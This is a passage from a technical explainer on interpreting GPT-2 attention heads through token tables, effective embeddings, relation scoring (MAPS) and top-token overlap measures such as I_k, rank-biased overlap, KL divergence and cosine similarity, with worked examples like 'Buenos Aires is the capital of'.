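where q_m, k_m and v_m are the m-th columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V, and o_m is the m-th row of W_O. Each term has rank one, and its two vectors each have as many numbers as a hidden state. The team calls these vectors subheads. Multiplying one by the embedding matrix gives a single ranked list, which is much easier to read than a table. They also found that the two vectors in a term share more top tokens than mismatched vectors do.

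This decomposition depends on the head's internal coordinates, which are arbitrary. Suppose q_1 and k_1 decode to cities, and q_2 and k_2 decode to colours. Rotating the head's coordinates by 45 degrees replaces the query vectors with (q_1 + q_2)/√2 and (q_1 − q_2)/√2, and changes the keys in the same way. The first subhead now decodes to a mixture of cities and colours, and the second has cities at the top and colours at the bottom, even though the sum of the two terms stays the same.

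A subhead's list therefore can't show that the head has a separate component for the list's topic. Showing that would require a decomposition that depends only on W_QK or W_OV, such as one based on singular vectors.

Conclusions about all the columns together are safer. Dar and colleagues projected the changes that training on film reviews had made to GPT-2 small. Randomly sampled changes in W_Q, W_K and W_V often decoded to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes in W_O did not. A different basis would mix the changed columns and alter their individual word lists, but together they would still span the same directions.

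### Effective embeddings

The tables so far use the raw embedding for both the input and the output of a head. This is ambiguous in later layers, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If a hidden state in layer 10 points toward the embedding of "cat", the current token might be "cat", or the model might be predicting "cat" next. With the logit lens, the input token is usually no longer the top-ranked token after the first layer, which suggests that the second explanation is more likely.

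Much of that change happens in the first MLP block. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) suggests that this block in GPT-2 small acts as a "further embedding". Researchers therefore often represent a source token by its effective embedding, the output of the first MLP block when it receives that token's embedding. If Ê is the matrix of these vectors, the tables become

effective OV table = Ê W_OV E^T

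effective QK table = Ê W_QK Ê^T

The output side of the OV table still uses E, because the table's entries are logits. For a head that attends to words the model is about to predict, E can also be the right choice for the destination side of the QK table. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) uses E for the destination and Ê for the source in its study of L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logits of words predicted to repeat.

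The effective embedding is still an approximation, since it leaves out what the first attention block adds and what later layers change. It is also wrong for heads in layer 0, because they run before the first MLP block.

For example, this correction reveals successor heads, which turn a token into the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the effective OV table to find them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers tested numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, letters, and both full and abbreviated names of days and months.

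A head passes the test for "Monday" if the "Monday" row of its effective OV table has a larger entry for "Tuesday" than for any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens tested. The test is fairly lenient for days, since the entry for "Tuesday" only has to be larger than six others rather than every other entry in the vocabulary, but it is much stricter for numbers.

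Gould and colleagues explain how a single matrix can do this for days, months and numbers. They found that the effective embeddings of Pythia-1.4B partly separate a token's position in its sequence from the sequence it belongs to. They trained a linear classifier to predict the last digit of a number from its effective embedding. Without further training, the classifier also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and letters. If "February" and "2" share a direction that represents "second", a head can map that direction to "third" for both.

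### Average embeddings and long embeddings

Two properties of the embeddings can distort a table even if one has chosen the right matrix. One is that they share a common component. Write each token's embedding as the average embedding μ plus a difference d. An entry in the QK table then has four parts:

e_i W_QK e_j^T = μ W_QK μ^T + d_i W_QK μ^T + μ W_QK d_j^T + d_i W_QK d_j^T

The first part is the same for every pair, and the second is the same for every source in a given row, so neither affects where a destination attends. The third gives some sources a higher score whatever the destination is, and only the last depends on the particular pair.

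Centring, which means subtracting μ from every embedding, leaves only the last part. This makes it easier to see which tokens a head matches, but it also removes the head's general preference for certain sources, which affects the model's attention. In the OV table, centring the source tokens removes what the head writes for an average token. Dar and colleagues centred the embeddings when they searched for MLP weights related to a topic, and reported that the results became easier to interpret.

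The other distortion comes from the length of the embeddings. In the small example, the entries for "cat" and "sat" promoting themselves are 4 and 1, but both would be 1 if we halved the embedding of "cat". A list of the largest entries therefore favours tokens with long embeddings.

The effect of embedding length on the table is mostly an artefact for a head's inputs, because layer norm rescales each hidden state before the head reads it. For the outputs, the effect is partly real, because GPT-2 doesn't rescale the rows of E when it computes logits. It therefore makes sense to correct an OV table for the length of the source token's embedding, but to be more careful about correcting for the length of the output token's embedding.

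Some tokens also appear in lists for no obvious reason. In the personal blog post *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick reports that the tokens closest to a vector in GPT-2 small are often either very common, such as "the", or very rare, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". McCormick hid lists dominated by such tokens, but notes that this probably hid some meaningful lists too.

The remaining lists include McCormick's rankings, for each head in layer 0, of the destinations that would attend to the word "home" in a sentence about baseball. Each ranking is close to reading one column of that head's QK table. L0H0 favoured baseball words such as "pitchers" and "Cubs", whereas L0H1 favoured variants of "home" and L0H8 favoured "mortgage" and "investors".

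### Scoring every head for known relations

Hand-picked lists can't show how common a relation is or whether a head uses it when the model runs. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) addressed both problems with a method called MAPS, which starts with a relation, such as country to capital, and measures how well each head's OV table fits it.

For a relation R, they collect a set D_R of token pairs (s, t), such as "France" and "Paris". The head's score is the share of pairs for which t is among the k largest entries in row s:

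score_R = (number of pairs in D_R with t in the top k of row s) / (number of pairs in D_R)

They set k to 10 for most relations and 1 for copying, and used larger values for the Llama models because their vocabularies are larger. To find heads that suppress a word instead of promoting it, they reversed the signs in the table. They used the effective embedding for the source tokens, except in layer 0 and in Llama-3.1 70B, where the raw embedding gave better results.

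A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This is well above chance, since a random ranking of GPT-2's vocabulary would put a given token in the top ten only about once in 5,000 cases. Elhelo and Geva also tested random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real OV matrices. In GPT-2 xl, the largest version, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed for some relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models (Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models).

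They tested 20 relations involving knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations on words. They ran each model on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and decoded every head's output at the last token to give the head a second score. The table shows how well the two scores agreed across the heads of GPT-2 xl, first when the head could attend only to the source word and then with normal attention.

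| Relation | Heads that pass | Best head's score | Correlation, source word only | Correlation, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 60 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Year to following year | 47 | 95% | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Copying a name | 71 | 92% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 88% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Word to synonym | 7 | 21% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Word to last letter | 0 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.20 |

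The high correlations in the fourth column show that the effective embedding approximates the hidden state of a single word well, at least for these relations. The correlations in the last column are lower, but reflect conditions closer to normal use, where a head also attends to other words. Correlations tend to be weakest for relations that no head implements well.

The scores also generalised to multi-token words, which a token table can't represent directly. Elhelo and Geva compared correlations for multi-token and single-token words in 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting. In 53 of them, the correlation for multi-token words was higher or at most 0.05 lower.

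To test whether the heads matter for the model's answers, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt. They compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, and they also measured the effect on a control task that used another relation. These are the accuracies for GPT-2 xl:

| Relation | Heads removed | Before | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control task, before and after |
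|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 38 | 88% | 0% | 86% | 71%, 72% |
| Year to following year | 54 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 71%, 45% |
| Copying a name | 133 | 76% | 0% | 65% | 71%, 60% |
| Object to category | 99 | 71% | 32% | 70% | 71%, 41% |
| Word to first letter | 62 | 18% | 16% | 18% | 4%, 15% |

The result for capitals is the most convincing because the model lost that ability completely while its performance on the control task was unaffected. For years and categories, performance on the control task also fell, so some of the removed heads must do other things. This is plausible because 38% of the heads that passed in GPT-2 xl implemented relations from more than one category.

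MAPS's results also matched those of earlier studies that had identified individual heads by running the model. MAPS recovered all the name-copying and name-suppressing heads from a study of GPT-2 small and the heads for capitals from a study of GPT-2 medium. It also found more heads with similar tables, 25 in the small model and 46 in the medium one. Those heads may be active in other tasks, but a matching table alone doesn't establish this.

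A list of relations chosen in advance will miss anything the researchers didn't think of. For a more open search, Elhelo and Geva measured how much W_OV stretches each token's vector:

‖e_t W_OV‖ / ‖e_t‖

Dividing by the length of e_t removes the advantage of long source embeddings. For each head, the language model GPT-4o was asked to describe any pattern in the top five outputs for each of the 30 tokens with the highest ratio. These token pairs had almost no overlap with the largest entries in the whole table, averaging 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 in GPT-2 xl.

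GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20 to 60% in the early and last layers. The patterns included capitalising a word, completing "inhib" to "inhibition" and mapping "day" to "month". When people checked a sample, they agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern.

MAPS can find only operations that can be written as token pairs, so it misses heads that work with positions or longer phrases. It also leaves out the QK matrix, so it can show that a head would turn "France" into "Paris", but not when the head would attend to "France".

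## Measuring the overlap of top tokens

To check whether a head's output decodes to the same words as the model's prediction, researchers count how many top tokens the two have in common. For a single head, one can compare the two lists of tokens by eye. This is impractical for thousands of vectors, and people easily see resemblances between long lists.

### Two overlap scores

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, decode two vectors x and y with the logit lens, take the k highest-ranked tokens of each, and calculate

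I_k(x, y) = |top_k(x) ∩ top_k(y)| / k

The vertical bars stand for the number of tokens in a set. The score is 0 if the lists have no token in common and 1 if they contain the same k tokens. Take two invented lists:

- x: "Paris", "France", "Lyon", "Rome", "Berlin"
- y: "France", "Paris", "Madrid", "city", "Lyon"

The two lists share three of their five tokens, so I_5 is 0.6. For the same lists, I_1 is 0 and I_2 is 1, so scores are comparable only at the same k. Katz and Belinkov use k = 50.

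Dar and colleagues sometimes use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Here that gives 3/7, or 0.43. The Jaccard index equals I_k / (2 − I_k), so the two scores rank pairs in the same order.

A layer's output is a sum of many vectors, and no single one of them need have much in common with the total. For this case Dar and colleagues pool the lists of m vectors and calculate the share of a hidden state's top tokens that the pool covers:

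R_k(x_1, …, x_m; h) = |top_k(h) ∩ (top_k(x_1) ∪ … ∪ top_k(x_m))| / k

Suppose the top four tokens of h are "Paris", "France", "city" and "the". One vector decodes to "Paris", "Lyon", "Seine" and "Louvre", and another to "city", "town", "capital" and "village". Each has an I_4 of 0.25 with h, but together they cover "Paris" and "city", so R_4 is 0.5. With only one vector, R_k equals I_k.

### The chance level

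If we draw two sets of 50 tokens at random, each token in the first set has a probability of 50/50,257 of also being in the second. The sets therefore share 50 × 50/50,257 ≈ 0.05 tokens on average, which makes the expected I_50 about 0.001. For any k, the expected I_k is k/50,257.

A single shared token gives an I_50 of 0.02, which is 20 times the chance level. But about one random pair in 20 shares at least one token, so a score of 0.02 for one pair means little. Only about one random pair in 870 shares two or more. An average of 0.02 over hundreds of unrelated prompts would also be far above chance. The probabilities for random pairs come from the hypergeometric distribution, which *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) also uses to test whether two sets of attention heads overlap more than random sets would.

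Katz and Belinkov also applied the logit lens to pairs of random vectors. The average I_50 was 0.002, twice the chance level, which they attribute to biases in the decoding. A short calculation shows why any such bias raises the score. Let p_t be the probability that token t reaches the top k for a random vector. Two independent vectors then share

Σ_t p_t²

tokens on average. The probabilities add up to k, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. If the lens favours some tokens over others, the expected overlap must rise. It would reach 0.002 if, for example, only half the vocabulary ever made the list.

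One cause is the learned offsets in GPT-2's final layer norm, which add the same scores to every list. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that these scores correlate with word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in GPT-2 small. When they removed the offsets from that model, the KL divergence between its average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 medium it rose only to 0.34, and in the two larger versions to 0.17. The web note *logitlens wob* shows the lens without the offset scores. Leaving them out lowers the baseline, but tokens with large-norm embeddings still get extreme scores more often than others.

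Random vectors are also too weak a baseline, because hidden states from real text favour common words more strongly than random vectors do. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, tested five models of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 short fragments from each of three text collections. In every case, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 fragments. The most frequent included "the", "and" and the comma.

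If a token appears in a fifth of all lists, two unrelated lists both contain it 4% of the time. That token alone adds 0.04 expected matches, whereas two random sets of ten tokens from GPT-2's whole vocabulary share only 0.002 tokens on average. Deleting such common tokens isn't a good remedy, because they are often the correct prediction. On one collection, a Pythia model's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was one of these tokens and 28% when it wasn't.

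A better baseline compares mismatched real vectors, such as a head's output on one prompt and the model's prediction on another. Both top-token lists then include the generally favoured tokens, so only the score above this baseline reflects the pair being tested.

For R_k, the chance level also depends on how many vectors one pools. A given token is missing from all m random lists with probability (1 − k/50,257)^m, so the expected score is

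1 − (1 − k/50,257)^m

| Vectors pooled | R_100 expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |

An R_100 of 0.2 would be impressive for ten vectors and unremarkable for a hundred.

### Weights compared with hidden states

Dar and colleagues used R_100 to test whether the most active weights decode to the same words as the hidden state they help produce. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from the IMDB dataset and recorded the hidden state at every token after every layer.

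For each hidden state, the team took the most active vectors from the layer's MLP block and attention heads. In the MLP block, each column of the first matrix, which they call a key, determines how strongly the block adds the matching row of the second matrix, which they call a value. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike those in an attention head. In the attention heads, each value subhead likewise determines how strongly the head adds the matching output subhead. The team scored these four kinds of vector separately.

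As a baseline, Dar and colleagues compared the same active vectors with a hidden state drawn at random from all those recorded. The active vectors covered more of the true hidden state's top tokens than of the random one's. A variant that used the model's final hidden state gave the same result. They conclude that the weights mirror the hidden states "at least to some extent".

Both comparisons pool the same vectors, so the number of vectors can't explain the difference. Part of the overlap is expected because the model adds MLP values and output subheads to the hidden state. The result for MLP keys and value subheads is more informative because these only read from the hidden state. A stricter baseline would take the random state from the same layer and review, to exclude words typical of either. The results for subheads also depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

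They also made a comparison that requires no text. In about 5% of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 MLP key-value pairs, or roughly 4,900 pairs, the key and the value share at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. Two random lists of 100 tokens would share 0.2 on average and would practically never share 15.

Dar and colleagues print a random selection of these pairs, and many have an obvious topic. In pair 400 of layer 21, both lists consist of months. In pair 23 of layer 17, they contain words such as "responsibility", "duties" and "oversee". Pair 8 of layer 10 has Japanese and Chinese names. The other 95% of pairs fall below the threshold but may still be related. Averaged over a layer, matching keys and values had a higher Jaccard index than keys and values paired at random within the layer.

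### What the count leaves out

I_k counts only exact token matches, so a list with "film" and "actor" and a list with "movie" and "actress" score 0, although a reader would say both are about the same topic.

Spelling variants can make the score too low or too high. If one list contains " hand" with a leading space and the other contains "hand", the tokens don't match. If both lists contain every variant, a single shared idea counts several times. For example, the lists for pair 907 in layer 23 of GPT-2 medium include many versions of "hand" and "hands" that differ only in capitals or a leading space.

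Such variants are common. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) examined a later OpenAI vocabulary, in which a word can have up to six forms that differ in spacing and capitalization. The 3,784 frequent English words that this vocabulary stores whole have an average of 4.2 forms each. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) also counted plurals as variants, and calculated that merging all variants would shrink the vocabularies of several recent models by 35 to 46%.

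One can merge the variants before counting, but they aren't fully interchangeable. " he" with a leading space is a pronoun, but without the space it can be part of an unrelated longer word. When Schäfer and colleagues trained models on merged vocabularies, the models generally predicted text less well. Merging also raises the overlap expected by chance, because fewer distinct tokens remain.

I_k also depends only on the top of each list, so it doesn't measure suppression. Katz and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". One head in layer 10 ranks "Mary" last of all tokens. This head strongly affects the score of "Mary", even though its top tokens may not overlap with the prediction at all.

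One can detect this by negating the head's output and recalculating I_k. However, the bottom of the list needs its own baseline because some tokens tend to appear there regardless of the vector. According to McCormick, GPT-2's built-in preferences are most negative for very rare tokens such as "RandomRedditor" and for many word fragments.

### Rank-weighted overlap

Order within the top k makes no difference to I_k. Compare the list x from above with y and with a third list, z, which contains the same tokens as y in another order:

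- x: "Paris", "France", "Lyon", "Rome", "Berlin"
- y: "France", "Paris", "Madrid", "city", "Lyon"
- z: "Madrid", "city", "Lyon", "France", "Paris"

Both y and z have an I_5 of 0.6 with x, but y agrees with x near the top and z doesn't. Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, developed for comparing search results, separates the two cases. It is a weighted average of I_d over every depth d:

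RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) I_d

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top of the lists. Suppose we stop at depth 5, set p to 0.9 and rescale the scores so that identical lists score 1. Then y scores 0.54 and z scores 0.25. At p = 0.9, depths beyond 50 make up only 0.5% of the full score.

RBO is better when the first few tokens matter most, for example when comparing a head's top token with the model's prediction. It also avoids the sharp cutoff of I_k, which at k = 50 gives full weight to a token at rank 50 but ignores one at rank 51. I_k is easier to interpret, and its chance level is simple to calculate.

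Ties can affect both measures. Logits rarely tie at full precision, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, represents numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5, so large logits often tie. If the software orders tied tokens by their number in the vocabulary, it breaks ties the same way in both lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that this kind of tie-breaking inflates RBO for search results. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a similar problem with sets of attention heads, whose high overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

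### Correlation over the whole vocabulary

One can also correlate all 50,257 pairs of scores instead of comparing only the top tokens. This includes suppressed tokens, and a strongly negative correlation indicates that the two vectors have opposite effects. Dar and colleagues used the absolute correlation to match layers between copies of BERT, another language model, that started from different random weights. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other copy after projection onto the vocabulary, but the matches looked random without it.

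Thousands of irrelevant tokens can determine a correlation over the full vocabulary, because the top 50 tokens make up only 0.1% of it. Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau have the same weakness. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) prefers rank-biased overlap (RBO) because Kendall's tau gives every rank equal importance. Correlation is therefore useful for comparing the overall effects of two vectors, but it is a poor check on whether people would read the same words in both lists of top tokens.

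### KL divergence

For two probability distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P_t log(P_t / Q_t)

KL divergence reflects differences in confidence, which rankings don't. If one prediction gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, every overlap score is 1, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is 0.33 bits.

KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it is the natural choice for complete predictions, such as those of the logit lens and the final layer. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses it with I_1 to test a replacement for a model's unembedding. I_1 measures how often the top token stays the same, and KL divergence measures how much the whole distribution changes. KL divergence is unsuitable for weights or the outputs of single heads because it requires a softmax, which, unlike a ranked list, depends on the scale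 of the scores.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity skips the vocabulary and measures the angle between the two vectors themselves:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is typically within 0.04 of zero for random vectors of GPT-2 small's width. It can be high for the vectors for "film" and "movie" even if their lists of top tokens don't overlap. It is also the better choice when a vector may act on later layers without promoting any readable words.

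The comparison makes sense only if both vectors are in the residual stream, and even there a shared direction can make unrelated vectors look similar. Kobayashi and colleagues reduced the average cosine similarity between word embeddings in BERT from 0.15 to 0.09 by removing the direction that encodes word frequency. Nielsen and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour searches by distance often return the same few vectors, whether or not they are related in meaning.

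Cosine similarity and correlation over the vocabulary would be almost the same if GPT-2's embeddings were spread evenly in all directions. Because they aren't, correlation gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings differ a lot and less to those that barely affect any token's score.

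## Projecting value vectors and head outputs

Token tables use embeddings in place of the hidden states that a head reads. When GPT-2 processes a real prompt, one can instead decode the vectors the head computes and use I_50 to check whether they share top tokens with the model's prediction. Katz and Belinkov (2023) did this for GPT-2 medium in *Interpreting Transformer's Attention Dynamic Memory and Visualizing the Semantic Information Flow*, an earlier version of *VISIT*.

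Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements in English. One example is "The capital of Norway is", with the answer "Oslo". GPT-2 medium gets only about 8% of these prompts right, and it often continues with a word such as "the". Katz and Belinkov therefore used 100 randomly selected prompts that the model answers correctly, and recorded its vectors at the last token, where it predicts the answer. They compared each head with three other vectors at that position:

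- the attention output, which is the sum of the outputs of the layer's 16 heads
- the block output, which is the hidden state after the layer's attention and MLP blocks
- the final output, which is the hidden state that the model turns into its prediction

### Reading a head with and without W_O

A head's weighted average of its values, z, has 64 numbers, but the logit lens needs 1,024. One can fill the other 960 places with zeros and decode the result directly, or first multiply z by the head's slice of the output matrix:

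direct reading: LogitLens((0, …, 0, z, 0, …, 0))

reading through W_O: LogitLens(z W_O)

The direct reading showed no alignment with any of the three vectors. The reading through W_O showed alignment that rose with depth and dropped somewhat in the last layers. Katz and Belinkov plot these scores as curves and give no averages in the text, so their result is best treated as a trend rather than a specific number of shared tokens.

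The direct reading fails because a head's internal coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose a head has width 2, and its vector z, after padding, lines up with two coordinates of the embeddings. In those coordinates, "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1). If z is (2, 0), the direct reading ranks "cat" first. Swapping the two columns of W_V and the two rows of W_O changes z to (0, 2), so the direct reading now ranks "dog" first. But z W_O is the same as before, so the model's predictions haven't changed.

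Direct readings of two heads wouldn't be comparable, because every head can have a different basis (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). Katz and Belinkov reach a similar conclusion from their results, and describe the 64 numbers as coefficients that determine how much of each row of W_O the head adds to the residual stream.

The failed direct reading is still useful as a control. If the offsets in the final layer norm caused the overlap, the direct reading would show the overlap too. The control can't rule out that heads write common words whatever the prompt. Ruling this out would require a baseline of mismatched prompts, which Katz and Belinkov don't report.

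Overlap with the block output also doesn't prove that the heads introduced the shared tokens. In the same experiment, the attention output had many top tokens in common with the hidden state the model then added it to. Some of the shared tokens were therefore already in the hidden state, and the heads reinforced them.

Overlap was low in all these comparisons in the first four to six of the 24 layers. Katz and Belinkov note that other researchers had seen this too and that nobody fully understands it. The plain logit lens often fails on early layers, so the low scores could mean that early heads encode something other than words or that they encode words in directions the unembedding can't decode.

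The drop at the end may have a different cause. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the final layer of GPT-2 and several other models lowers the probability of correct answers. That layer's heads add frequent tokens to the residual stream, and its MLP block pushes the prediction towards an average token. Heads that write frequent words would share fewer tokens with a prediction such as "Oslo", but neither study tested this directly.

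### The largest heads

The 16 heads differ greatly, which the averages over them don't show. Katz and Belinkov ranked the heads in each layer by the norm (length) of z W_O and found that only the few largest shared top tokens with the attention output. They also plotted the largest head's overlap with the block output and the final output, and report that the head's influence on both grows gradually. They conclude that the attention block works as a "selective association gate", which lets a few heads determine the words it adds.

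Measuring the norm after W_O was the right choice because, as Kim points out, scaling W_V up and W_O down by the same factor changes the norm of z but not what the head adds to the residual stream.

The finding follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose 16 heads write in perpendicular directions, one with a norm of 5 and the others with a norm of 1. Their sum has a norm of √(25 + 15), or 6.3. The large head has a cosine similarity of 5 / 6.3 = 0.79 with the sum, and each small head has one of 0.16. The large head's top tokens will therefore tend to dominate the combined list, even if all 16 directions are random. The experiment also shows that the outputs of real heads differ enough in norm for this to happen, and that the dominant head's words appear in the prediction.

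Treating the norm as a measure of importance is a further assumption, and it seems to be wrong for some vectors that Katz and Belinkov themselves found in GPT-2 medium. In each of layers 18 to 23, at least one of the 4,096 MLP neurons was among the 100 most active on more than 85% of the prompts. At least one of these neurons per layer decoded to function words. The neurons had exceptionally large norms, but their token probabilities were closer to uniform than usual, which suggests that they change the prediction little.

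Lv and colleagues looked for the heads that matter in GPT-2 small on 225 prompts asking for a country's capital. They replaced a head's output with its average over prompts about different countries, and found that L9H8 and L10H0 were the most helpful. Here too, the norms of the head outputs showed nothing meaningful.

Another measure of importance is the amount that a head adds to the logit of the correct token, known as direct logit attribution. It ignores large outputs that have nothing to do with the answer. However, the usual calculation keeps the standard deviation in the final layer norm fixed. If one actually removes a head's output c from the final hidden state r, the standard deviation changes from σ to σ′. Leaving out centring and gains, the logit of a token with embedding e then changes by

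r · e / σ − (r − c) · e / σ′ = c · e / σ′ + (1/σ − 1/σ′) r · e

The second term depends on the rest of the hidden state, so decoding the head's output alone can't show it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the usual calculation differed from the true direct effect by an average of 49% of that effect's typical size.

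Influential heads don't always decode to sensible words. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) decoded the five heads with the highest estimated influence on the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. Most produced relevant words, but some didn't, so selecting only heads that decode to relevant words would miss some influential ones.

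### The most attended values

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors v_j W_O, one for each source token j. McCormick calls each one the source token's "message". Katz and Belinkov decoded these vectors and compared each with the output of its head.

From about the fourth layer on, the one to three top-ranked values shared tokens with the head's output. The others shared almost none, although the longest prompt had only 14 tokens. This held for heads in general, and none stood out after the first few layers. The values were ranked by attention score according to the text, but by norm according to a caption to the detailed results.

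As with the largest heads, some of this follows from the weighted sum, because a value with an attention weight of 0.8 naturally affects the result more than one with a weight of 0.02. Still, it suggests that to find out why a head promotes a word, one can usually start with the one or two source tokens it attends to most.

Value vectors also tended to retain some information about their source token. Katz and Belinkov found that the lens assigned this token a probability above the near-zero level of a random token, and that the probability was higher in later layers. This fits the copying heads that other researchers found in OV tables.

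Lv and colleagues found a similar link between attention and output in L9H8 and L10H0. The more strongly the last token attended to the country, the larger the dot product of the head's output with the country's embedding, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. Besides copying the country, L9H8 could also produce its capital. When they applied the head's OV matrix to the hidden state at the country's position, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens, and some appeared even when they used the country's embedding instead.

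Because a head's output is a sum of terms from each source token, one can also divide its effect among those tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does this for GPT-2 XL on prompts that end in "plays the sport of". For some heads, the subject (the player's name) contributes more than ten times as much to the correct sport as the words that state the relation. For others the ratio is reversed, and a third group draws on both. The cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but the division shows which source tokens a head's support for the answer comes from, which its top-token list alone can't show.

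### How general the pattern is

Katz and Belinkov saw the same pattern when they repeated the comparison of the largest heads on GPT-2 XL, which answers about 14% of CounterFact prompts correctly. They also ran it on randomly chosen prompts without checking the answers. The curves were almost the same, even though most of these predictions must have been wrong and many were function words.

The second check shows that the pattern isn't specific to recalling facts. A head can share tokens with a prediction of "the" as easily as with one of "Oslo", so the overlap is less informative about knowledge.

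The prediction developed differently in the two sets of prompts. When GPT-2 medium answered correctly, the probability of its final token became high around the middle layers, whereas when it was wrong, the final token had a moderate probability from earlier layers on. Katz and Belinkov suggest that factual knowledge may be stored deeper in the model than the knowledge it needs to predict common words.

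All of these prompts are short factual statements in English, and both models belong to the same family. The experiment doesn't show whether heads behave the same way on long texts, code or other languages.

### "Buenos Aires is the capital of"

One prompt shows how the readings fit together. GPT-2 small correctly completes "Buenos Aires is the capital of" with "Argentina". Katz and Belinkov looked at layer 8, where the word becomes the leading candidate, and followed it back to its source:

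| Vector | Where it comes from | Reading with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the layer at "of" | Layers 0 to 7 | "Argentina" has a probability below 1% |
| Most attended value of L8H11 | Source token "Aires" | Top tokens are "Aires", "Argentine", "Argent" and "Argentina" |
| Output of L8H11 | Weighted sum of the head's values | Top token is "Argentina" |
| Output of the layer at "of" | Input plus all heads and the MLP block | "Argentina" has a probability of about 63% |

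L8H11 was selected because its output has the largest norm in the layer. At the last token, "of", this head attends most strongly to "Aires". The value vector at "Aires" already combines the names of the city and the country, and the head carries both to the end of the prompt. When projected onto the vocabulary, the value vector ranks "Aires" first, while the head's output ranks "Argentina" first, probably because of the values from less attended tokens.

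The "Aires" row of the head's OV table would give only a rough idea of this step, because by layer 8 the hidden state at "Aires" can include information from "Buenos".

Across the layer, the odds of "Argentina" rise by a factor of more than 160. The other 11 heads and the MLP block contribute to this increase along with L8H11. Katz and Belinkov don't claim that L8H11 controls the prediction alone, and they didn't remove the head or change its values to see whether the model would still give the same answer. The example gives a plausible account of where the word came from, but testing it would require intervening in the model.

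### A graph of one prediction

Tracing a word by hand requires decoding many vectors, so Katz and Belinkov built a tool that draws the calculation as a flow graph. Its nodes are vectors or small groups of neurons, and its edges show how the model combines them. Each node is labelled with its top token, and its colour shows how highly it ranks the model's final prediction. An edge's width reflects an attention score, a neuron's activation or the norm of a vector that enters a sum.

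A complete graph would have thousands of nodes per layer, so the tool keeps every head's query and output, but only the most active neurons and the keys and values with the highest attention scores. Users can choose which layers to draw and hover over a node to see more of its list. According to the code's documentation, the tool also works with GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 7B.

On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the probability of "Tokyo" rises from below 1% to 25% across one attention block of GPT-2. The top tokens of the two largest heads are "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". Neither head ranks "Tokyo" first, but their sum can. In an example with invented scores, one head gives "Yamato" 6 and "Tokyo" 5, and the other gives "cities" 6 and "Tokyo" 4, so together they give "Tokyo" 9 and the other two words 6 each. Labeling each head with only its top token can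 therefore omit the token that the heads together favor most.

The graph also labels the most active rows of W_O. These labels are less trustworthy because both the labels and the choice of rows depend on a head's arbitrary coordinates, as do the lists for subheads. The labels for values and whole heads don't have this problem because the tool decodes values and head outputs after applying W_O.

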